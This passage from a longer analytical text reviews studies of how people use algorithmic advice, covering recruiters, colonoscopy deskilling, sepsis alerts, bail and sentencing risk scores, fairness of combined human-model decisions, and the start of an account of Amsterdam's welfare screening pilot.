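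Officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but ignored differences of a point or two. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and it did not compare having a score with having none. It is also not evidence of selective reliance, because college admissions have no agreed right answer against which to judge an override. The officers were experienced, had essays and recommendation letters to read, and knew the score only as a rough signal, so their position differed from that of a caseworker with a full queue and a flag marked "likely error".

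Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial comparing judges' decisions with and without scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that uses nine factors. Providing the scores had little overall effect on the decisions. Judges can agree with a recommendation most of the time simply because they would have decided the same way without it.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Researchers can check the correct answers in some tasks, though not in admissions. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were correct. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

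The experiment randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a benchmark that was always right. The instructions stated the accuracy. Recruiters first judged 4 applications without AI, then 8 with their assigned help, if any, and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table's figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus the AI's estimated effect.

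| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy including confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application and did slightly better than those with the stronger one. The evidence for the difference in time is much stronger than the evidence for the difference in performance. The difference in performance is borderline on the ten-point scale, which also reflects how confident recruiters were (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls), and could easily be chance when decisions are scored only as right or wrong (p of about 0.5).

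Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model of effort. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and careful checking always reveals the truth but takes effort worth 0.1, so checking is worth 0.9 overall. If the AI leaves the recruiter 75% sure, following it is worth only 0.75, so the recruiter checks and decides correctly. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 95% sure, following it is worth 0.95, so the recruiter stops checking and is wrong one time in twenty. The better AI leads to worse decisions even though the recruiter acts sensibly. An employer who bears the consequences of mistakes would want the recruiter to check more.

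The argument depends heavily on the assumption that checking always reveals the truth. Recruiters without AI were right only 72.3% of the time, so their own judgement was a poor test of an AI that was right 85% of the time. Recruiters who had that AI were right 74.4% of the time, although following it every time would have made them right in about 85% of cases. If its accuracy held in the main phase, they overrode it in about 26 of every 100 applications, correcting about 8 errors and introducing about 18. That looks more like under-reliance than inattention. They also spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. The weaker AI made people work harder than usual, but there is little sign that the stronger one made them work less.

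The experiment supports measuring how the person and the model perform together, since a gain of ten percentage points in the model's accuracy brought no detectable gain in the recruiters' decisions. It isn't a good reason to buy a worse model deliberately. Experience may also matter. The benefit of the weaker AI came mostly from recruiters with more experience in the field, who gained less than novices from the perfect AI because they were more willing to trust their own judgment.

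### Endoscopists without the AI

People who rely on a model for long enough may also get worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

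Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others, so the researchers could measure how the same doctors performed without it. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

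Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less attentive when working without the tool. But the study compared the periods before and after without randomisation, so other changes between them could also explain the result. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients may also have differed in ways that the records did not capture.

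Explanations other than lost skill are hard to dismiss because, even with the AI switched on, the study's detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% doctors had achieved before it arrived. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but a busier clinic or lower-risk patients would tend to reduce detection both with and without AI, while lost skill would mainly reduce it without AI. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

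In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a different interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the tool to spot polyps may practise this skill less and focus on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. This shift is harmless only if somebody makes sure the doctors can still cope when the tool fails. The letter recommends measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the tool off. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

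A prospective trial in Norway has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after removal. Almost all of that remaining gain disappeared after adjusting for which doctors had performed the examinations.

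The two studies are compatible because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the tool. Their trial also has limitations, since three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and the trial did not count small polyps, where AI tends to help most.

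The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, some of whom had helped to develop the AI tool being studied. It reports that unaided detection did not decline over three years at one centre, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) notes that, in the same study, doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas and detected invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter attributes this to the tool drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, the usual detection rate could stay high while detection of dangerous growths got worse.

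There is therefore little evidence so far that AI permanently deskills doctors who perform colonoscopies. It remains plausible that their performance drops temporarily on days when the tool is off, and such a drop would matter for any office whose software sometimes fails. For example, a caseworker who has stopped looking for wrong income figures because the model usually marks them may not start again during an outage.

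### What changed in four workplaces

Experiments usually keep the job fixed and vary the advice. Field researchers spend months in a workplace and can see the job itself change.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate bone age. In every department, the tool's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologist less certain. Only the lung specialists regularly incorporated the results into their final judgements. They had developed a habit of questioning each result, going back to the images and trying to relate what the tool had marked to what they knew. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this,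 and the tools contributed little to their diagnoses.

Nobody's role changed in that hospital, and the radiologists still made the final decisions. The lung specialists added a step after their first reading, and that step took time. Selective reliance in this case was more a work practice that the department had to make time for than an attitude towards AI.

Roles changed much more at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, studied Sepsis Watch, a tool that estimates which emergency patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alerts went to nurses on the hospital's rapid response team. They watched the scores on a tablet, looked at the patient's chart and phoned the emergency doctor, who decided on treatment. The nurses worked outside the emergency department, so they had not seen the patient and might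 not know the doctor they were calling.

A nurse who tells a doctor that a patient may have sepsis goes against the usual hierarchy. The nurses learned to judge when a doctor could take a call, to gather enough from the chart to explain why the patient needed attention, and to phrase the warning so that it did not sound like an order. This work made the risk score usable for busy doctors. Doctors still decided on treatment, while nurses gained a new kind of discretion over how and when to raise the alarm. Elish and Watkins used qualitative methods, which can show how the alerts became usable but cannot measure how many lives they saved.

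Nurses in local clinics in Thailand photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to check for retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read the images. A Google tool meant to shorten this wait could give a result within minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use in 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The tool rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the room was not dark enough. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads.

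The nurses now had to retake photographs, sometimes of eyes they thought they could assess themselves. Under the study's rules, a patient whose image the tool rejected had to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Some nurses began to discourage patients from taking part. They were protecting patients from the travel and lost pay, which the tool's accuracy figures did not measure, but the research team saw this as under-use of an accurate tool. The team later changed the rule so that a specialist would review the rejected images and the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

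*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of a Dutch police system that predicted where and when crimes were likely to occur. Intelligence officers, whose job was to pass the predictions on to police managers, gradually took on discretion that the system's designers had not given them. They began as messengers. When managers wanted to know the reasons for a prediction, which the system could not supply, the officers became interpreters and worked out their own explanations. Eventually they acted as curators, choosing what to present and substituting their own judgement for the predictions.

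The managers had gained an influential new adviser without deciding to appoint one. It is unclear whether policing improved, since the officers may have known their districts better than the system did. But anyone who assessed the system by what the police then did would also have been assessing the officers. According to Lee and colleagues, Brayne and Christin found something similar in an American police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation instead of removing it.

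Adaptation can clearly improve on a model's output. The lung specialists, the sepsis nurses and the hotline workers all added information or judgement that the software lacked. Schechtman and colleagues studied a programme at Georgia State University in which an algorithm helps advisers support students. They estimate that advisers plausibly chose about two-thirds of their interventions using information the algorithm lacked. Overriding a model can also widen or narrow gaps between groups.

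### Repair work that nobody records

Elish and Watkins call what the sepsis nurses did *repair work*. A new tool disrupts how people work together, and somebody has to restore that cooperation by making calls, smoothing over conflicts and filling in missing context. Every case above includes some repair work, and most of it would be hard to find in an organisation's records.

Software logs the kinds of events its designers expected. A database might hold the time of an alert and the time of the treatment, but not the ten minutes that a nurse spent reading the chart and waiting for the doctor to finish with another patient. Repair work also tends not to be in anyone's job description, and it is often done by people with less status than those whose decisions it supports. Successful repairs leave little trace, because the patient gets the antibiotics and the case looks routine. Some staff also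 have good reason not to mention a workaround, since it may break the written procedure.

A manager looking for savings can see the work of correcting a model's mistakes as waste. Suppose a benefits office's model flags 100 applications in a month, and 40 of them contain no error. In 10 of those 40, the applicant cannot get a payslip in time, so a caseworker spends 20 minutes phoning for other proof and then approves the application. The database shows only that flagged files take longer than expected. The manager replaces the calls with a standard letter and a deadline, which saves over three hours a month but removes the step that allowed caseworkers to approve those 10 applications.

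The 10 applicants miss the deadline and the office refuses them. Each refusal is entered in the database as a confirmed error, so the recorded share of correct flags rises from 60% to 70%. The model has not changed and the decisions are worse, but both the software and the staff look better in the office's figures, so nobody would think to resume the calls.

The same gap in the records causes trouble when a tool is adopted elsewhere. If a hospital bought the sepsis software because of its results at Duke, but gave no nurse the time to watch the tablet and make the calls, it would have only part of what produced those results.

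Organisations need not preserve every workaround, because repair work is often a sign of a fault that somebody could fix at its source. In Durham, the composite team did well partly because it didn't create the extra work that the conventional groups left for one another. Thai nurses retook photographs in bright rooms, where curtains would have been a better solution. The fix has to come before the workaround is removed, however. An office can safely drop the telephone calls once caseworkers have another way to verify income, but if it drops them sooner, applicants bear the effects of the fault.

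## Why a fairer classifier can leave decisions no fairer

People override a model more readily in some cases than in others, and the cases they override more readily may come mostly from one group. The final decisions can then treat two groups differently even when the classifier treats them alike.

In a hypothetical example, the benefits office screens two groups of 1,000 recipients, and 200 people in each group need investigation. In each group the model correctly flags 160 of the 200 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, so its false positive rate is 10% for both. Reviewers then decide which flags to investigate. Most people in group A have a single employer who can confirm their wages by phone, and reviewers clear half of the wrong flags. Many people in group B work irregular shifts for several employers, and reviewers clear only a fifth of the wrong flags.

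| | Group A | Group B, same model | Group B, adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who need no investigation | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong flags | 80 (10%) | 80 (10%) | 50 (6.25%) |
| Wrong flags that reviewers clear | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong investigations | 40 (5%) | 64 (8%) | 40 (5%) |

The original model has equal false positive rates across groups, yet innocent people in group B are 60% more likely to be investigated, even if no reviewer is prejudiced. With the adjusted model, innocent people in each group are investigated at the same rate, although the model's false positive rates are unequal.

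A group's final false positive rate depends on how people respond to the model's flags and also to its non-flags:

final rate = (model's false positive rate × share of wrong flags that reviewers uphold) + (share of people the model correctly leaves unflagged × share of those whom reviewers investigate anyway)

For group B and the original model, this is 10% × 80% + 90% × 0 = 8%. If reviewers also investigated 5% of the 720 people in group B whom the model had correctly not flagged, they would add 36 wrong investigations, and the final rate would be 12.5%, higher than the model's own 10%. True positive rates work the same way, since reviewers can clear correct flags too.

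Adjusting the model to offset the reviewers' habits can fail when those habits change. If the office later found a quick way to verify shift workers' wages, reviewers might clear half of the wrong flags in group B as well. With the adjusted model, the final rates would then be 5% for group A and about 3% for group B.

### Fair parts in an unfair system

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved that classifiers that are each fair in isolation can form an unfair system when combined. They worked mainly with individual fairness, which requires that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. In online advertising, one of the settings they studied, an employer might bid the same amount to show a job advert to equally qualified people, while a grocery service bids more for new parents. If only the highest bidder's advert appears, new parents will rarely see the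 job, even though the employer ignores parenthood when bidding.

Checks that have equal error rates across groups can still produce unequal decisions when combined. Suppose a benefits office runs two automatic checks, one on income and one on rent, and each wrongly flags 10% of the correct applications in both groups. In group A, the two checks wrongly flag the same applications. In group B, they wrongly flag different ones. If the office investigates every application with at least one flag, it wrongly investigates 10% of correct applications in group A and 20% in group B. If it requires both flags, the figures are 10% and zero. Testing each check separately would not reveal either disparity, because the difference comes from how the flags overlap.

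The person who reviews a classifier's output is also part of the system. Morgan and Pass (2019) analysed a classifier that advises a person and found a conflict between avoiding discrimination in the classification and avoiding it in the person's decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) summarises the result as showing that both are possible together only in trivial cases.

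### Hiding the group from the model

One common way to make a model fairer is to remove group membership from its inputs. Gillis and colleagues show why this can reduce disparity when a machine decides but not when it advises a biased person. In their mathematical model, a decision is a number, such as an estimated overpayment, and disparity is the difference between the decisions for two people with the same recorded features but from different groups. The person deciding wants to be accurate but starts out believing the groups differ more than they do.

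In a hypothetical benefits office, shift workers' overpayments average $30 and other applicants' average $26, and the two groups are the same size. A caseworker believes the averages are $40 and $20. The office could use a group-blind model, which gives one average for everyone with the same features, or a group-aware model, which gives a separate average for each group. The table applies when the model has plenty of accurate training data and the caseworker knows this.

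| Who decides | Shift workers | Others | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| Group-blind model alone | $28 | $28 | $0 |
| Group-aware model alone | $30 | $26 | $4 |
| Caseworker with group-blind model | $38 | $18 | $20 |
| Caseworker with group-aware model | $30 | $26 | $4 |

Hiding the group from the model removes the disparity when the model decides alone, but not when a caseworker makes the decision. The group-blind figure of $28 shows the caseworker only that their overall average of $30 was $2 too high. Because it contains no information about the gap between the groups, the caseworker lowers both estimates by $2 and keeps the $20 gap. Group-aware figures would show directly that the caseworker's belief about the gap is mistaken.

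With less training data, the caseworker moves only part of the way towards the group-aware figures. In the simplest version of the model, the expected disparity is then

(σ²δ + ½nτ²Δ) ÷ (σ² + ½nτ²)

where δ is the gap the caseworker believed in, Δ is the true gap, *n* is the number of training cases, σ² is how much individual cases vary and τ² is how unsure the caseworker was to begin with. This is a weighted average of belief and truth. If the two weights are equal, the disparity is halfway between $20 and $4, at $12. More data, or a less stubborn caseworker, brings it closer to $4.

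Hiding the group can also make disparity larger than it would be with no model. Suppose the caseworker is certain of the $20 estimate for other applicants but unsure of the $40 estimate for shift workers, and the group-blind average is $32 instead of the expected $30. The caseworker will attribute the entire difference to shift workers and raise their estimate to $44, which widens the gap from $20 to $24.

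The usual trade-off between equality and accuracy can also disappear. When the model decides alone, the group-blind version removes the disparity but is $2 off for each group. When the caseworker decides, the group-blind version leaves each estimate $8 off, so the group-aware version gives more equal and more accurate results.

These results depend on a caseworker who is wrong about the facts but willing to learn. A caseworker who dislikes shift workers, or whose mind no evidence could change, would not respond this way. The training data must also be accurate. A group-aware model trained on records that exaggerate shift workers' errors, as in the earlier example of uneven checking, would confirm the caseworker's prejudice. The law may also forbid using a protected characteristic, and Gillis and colleagues expect similar results when a developer removes close proxies for it.

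Some evidence from real employers suggests that people fill gaps in their information with beliefs about groups. Gillis and colleagues cite research by Agan and Starr on "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. The policies increased racial discrimination in callbacks.

Gillis and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which 1,241 participants made 14,248 guesses about how well other people had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. That average was randomly chosen to cover either men and women together or only the test-taker's own gender. Women had done better overall, but when participants saw combined averages, they guessed on average that men had done better. When they saw separate averages, the difference between their guesses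 for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

This preliminary result fits the theory less well than it first appears. Fewer of the women had four-year degrees, and participants seem to have misjudged how education related to scores for each gender. Participants given combined averages rated men and women of similar age and education about equally. Separate averages raised the ratings of women, which made those ratings more accurate but widened the gap between similar men and women. The gender-aware advice therefore increased disparity as the theory defines it.

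### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

In two American states, judges have applied the same advice unevenly. Kentucky has used algorithms to score defendants' risk since 1976, according to *Who decides*, a Minneapolis Fed article on research by the economist Albright. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Defendants given money bail must post money before they can leave jail, so not setting it is the more lenient choice.

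Albright used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, by comparing cases on either side of the cut-off before and after June 2011. Judges could already consider the scores, so the recommendation should have made no difference if it affected only their predictions. Instead, lenient bail increased by 50%. Albright argues that a visible mistake does less harm to a judge who was following official advice. But Albright also found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

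A gap like this can arise even if no individual judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Stevenson's earlier research on Kentucky, quoted in Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), found that risk assessment benefited white defendants more because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within a county, release increased by similar amounts for both groups.

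For example, suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black low-risk defendants, and its judges follow the lenient recommendation 80% of the time for both groups. An urban county has 500 of each, and its judges follow it 50% of the time for both groups. Across the two counties, 69% of white defendants but only 55% of Black defendants avoid money bail. Judges in each county already treat Black and white defendants equally, so training them to do so would not close the gap. The state would have to get urban judges to follow the recommendation as often as rural judges do.

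Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. They attribute this to judges systematically departing from the advice. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

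Race was one predictor of these departures. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, and suggest bias against an out-group as a possible reason. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), an announcement of a talk by Stevenson, also mentions racial disparities in the risk score itself. But the judges' leniency towards young defendants should have narrowed the racial gap somewhat, since Black defendants are younger on average in American criminal data. Judges' freedom to override the score can therefore both help and harm the same group.

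In a simulation that replaced judges with an algorithm, Kleinberg and colleagues (reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while reducing racial disparities. These estimates assume that everyone follows the model, which judges in Kentucky and Virginia did not do.

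Across all studies of courts, the average effect of risk scores on disparities seems small. In the first randomised field trial of a pretrial risk score, judges who received the score had about the same false positive and false negative rates as judges who did not, and this held across race and gender. Lawson and colleagues' review of 21 articles also found little evidence of unequal effects on racial and ethnic groups, but few of the studies were of high quality.

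In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), an online experiment, participants predicted how risky defendants would be before trial, with or without a risk assessment. Those who saw the assessment made more accurate predictions and fewer false positives for both Black and white defendants, although they still did worse than the assessment alone. But seeing it also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. The participants were not judges, but the experiment shows that average accuracy can improve while a gap between groups grows.

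### Biased advice in hiring and lending

In the court studies, people often added a disparity of their own, whereas in hiring experiments, people who had shown no racial preference adopted the model's preference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. The candidates had matched qualifications, and their names and affinity-group memberships indicated their race. Without AI, or with simulated AI that had no racial preference, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, people chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time.

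Experienced professionals in another experiment followed biased advice much less closely. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between the two applicants for a job or a loan in each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the applicants they picked did well at arithmetic or repaid more money. The researchers randomly gave them no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The instructions warned that relying on the generic AI could lead to discrimination.

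Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following either AI. Some of the difference from the experiment by Wilson and colleagues may arise because candidates in that experiment had matched qualifications, and people have more reason to accept a recommendation when little else separates two candidates.

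The generic AI nonetheless changed whom participants chose. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians. Removing gender and nationality from the model therefore affected their choices, even though they ignored much of its advice.

The gender gap closed, but the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, even though the model was equally blind to both. Germans preferred Germans and Italians preferred Italians, and participants' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with either AI as without one. The theory of Gillis and colleagues predicts roughly this result when advice contains no information about the group, but that theory concerns mistaken beliefs, and some of these participants may simply have preferred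 their compatriots.

### Where people narrowed the gap

Human discretion has also reduced disparities. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed the workers. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. The workers' actual decisions reduced that gap to 9 points.

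Workers said they looked at each family's whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm could not take into account. Some knew, for example, that a long history with public services could raise a family's score without meaning that a child was now in danger.

The 20-point figure is a calculation, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone. The smaller gap is a difference in how often the county investigated each group, not in how often it was wrong, so it does not prove that decisions became fairer. Workers could have narrowed the gap by sparing Black families needless investigations or by missing Black children who needed help. Nobody can fully check which happened, because the county learns much less about families it does not investigate.

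Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, also chose a more balanced set of people than their algorithm recommended. They search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy, and the site hides names, photos and gender. Since 2023, the site has first shown them 100 candidates recommended by AI, whom they can examine or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment and a lower ratio means that women were less likely to be contacted.

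| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top picks, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who examined the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – from their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists. But recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations, partly based on its industry and how hard it seemed to fill. The AI's own top picks had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters looked, compared with 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 where they did not. So the AI's picks for the two sets of vacancies already differed by about 0.03 before recruiters chose anyone. That could account for most of the 0.041 difference between recruiters who used the recommendations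 and those who skipped them.

The comparison within the vacancies where recruiters looked at the recommended list is more convincing. The AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters chose from the list had a ratio of 0.791. The ratio also rose with the attention candidates received, from 0.650 for those recruiters only saw in the list to 0.743 for those whose CVs they opened. It is unclear how recruiters raised the ratio without seeing anyone's gender. The AI may have learned from decisions made when names and photos were still visible, and a recruiter who reads a whole CV may notice relevant experience that the AI undervalued.

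There is little sign that the more balanced lists were worse. Vacancies with a higher ratio got very slightly more positive replies from candidates. But Jobindex does not know whom employers hired, and the ratio compares all the women and men in the database, whether or not they were qualified for a particular job. The ratio also depends heavily on the mix of vacancies, since it was 0.59 for electricians and 1.39 for senior executives. Recruiters were more likely to favour men in female-dominated occupations than women in male-dominated ones.

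Cheng and colleagues compare people using a model with the model alone, while Wilson and colleagues compare people using a model with people who have none. Their findings can both be right if the model is more biased than its users, because people using it may then show less disparity than the model alone but more than they would without it.

### Telling people that a model is biased

If people can correct a model's bias, showing them where the bias is may help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 Americans who decided whether to grant parole. The researchers copied each criminal history across Black and white, male and female profiles, so that the groups had identical rates of reoffending. Participants decided some cases alone, some with a simulated AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation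 and a chart showing how racially biased the AI supposedly was.

Daish and colleagues measured the gap in each participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. The gaps were smallest with the chart, so the researchers concluded that the chart made decisions fairer. But participants also made more decisions with the chart, which alone would shrink the gaps.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
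|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average accuracy gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance alone, in points | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

The last row assumes an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, close to the average in all three conditions. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates might by luck get three of one group and two of the other right, a gap of 25 percentage points. Luck tends to produce smaller gaps with 16 candidates from each group. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not affect the results, but the gaps they found are no larger than chance would produce. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that participants were initially biased or that the chart changed how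 biased they were.

Other results are also hard to interpret. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, while the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. The 45% is strange, because anyone with 60% accuracy on this balanced set of cases must be right in more than half of their refusals. It may reflect how the researchers treated participants who refused few or no candidates. The AI's advice was right only half the time, the charts were random, and participants found the system harder to use with the charts. A chart based on a real model's errors might still help, but a fair test would need the same number of decisions in every condition.

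### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, draws a more radical conclusion from research of this kind. He argues that the question of whether an algorithm is fair can mean two things. It can be about the algorithm's statistical properties, which have only a tenuous connection to what happens to people, or about the whole decision-making system, which nobody can judge by examining the algorithm. In his view, treating an answer to the first question as an answer to the second is a category error.

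Kentucky is one of Narayanan's main examples, because the racial gap there came from how judges in different counties responded. Fairness measured on test data may also not hold once an agency starts using the model, as Amsterdam found when it piloted welfare screening. Narayanan would rather study what he calls algorithmic bureaucracies, which include the officials who set goals, the staff who handle cases and the people whose cases they decide.

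He also objects that equal treatment is too narrow a goal. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, had a false positive rate nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan questions whether equal rates would have made the tool just, since courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not committed, on the basis of scores that were difficult to challenge. A hiring tool can also pass a bias audit without being any good at identifying suitable employees. Journalists found that one video interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

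These are good reasons not to treat a fairness audit as proof that a decision process is just, but weaker reasons to ignore the model's error rates. If reviewers uphold every flag and never investigate anyone else, the model's false positive rate is the final false positive rate. Although the professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues followed advice only slightly more often than chance, the model's bias still reversed which gender they favoured. Narayanan himself mentions cases in which it was reasonable to change or withdraw a biased model, including Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased CV screener.

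The model's errors also limit what reviewers can correct. Reviewers who examine only flagged cases can clear people the model wrongly flagged, but they never see those it wrongly left out. In the opening example, the model misses 40 of the 200 people in each group who need investigation, and reviewers cannot find them even if they read the flagged files carefully. If a flag led to help instead of an investigation, a model that missed more people in one group would leave more of that group without help, however fair the reviewers were.

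Narayanan accepts part of this reply. He considers equal error rates a meaningful diagnostic that can alert an agency to discrimination somewhere in the system, but he does not think developers should have to achieve them. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about what rules should require. A rule requiring equal error rates in the model is easy to check before an agency buys it, but would forbid the adjusted model in the opening example, even though that model led to equal rates of wrong investigation. A rule requiring equal error rates in final decisions would allow that model, but an agency could check compliance only after reviewers had started work, and only if it found out the truth about enough of the people they had cleared.

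## Amsterdam's welfare screening pilot, step by step

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, a classifier that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city tried hard to make it fair. It also measured the bias of the caseworkers who already made these selections, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model.

Much of the public evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall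 findings.

### Screening by caseworkers

Under the old process, a caseworker reviewed each application and sent doubtful ones to the enforcement department. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and payments might be delayed in the meantime. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of the investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article that Lighthouse Reports produced with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

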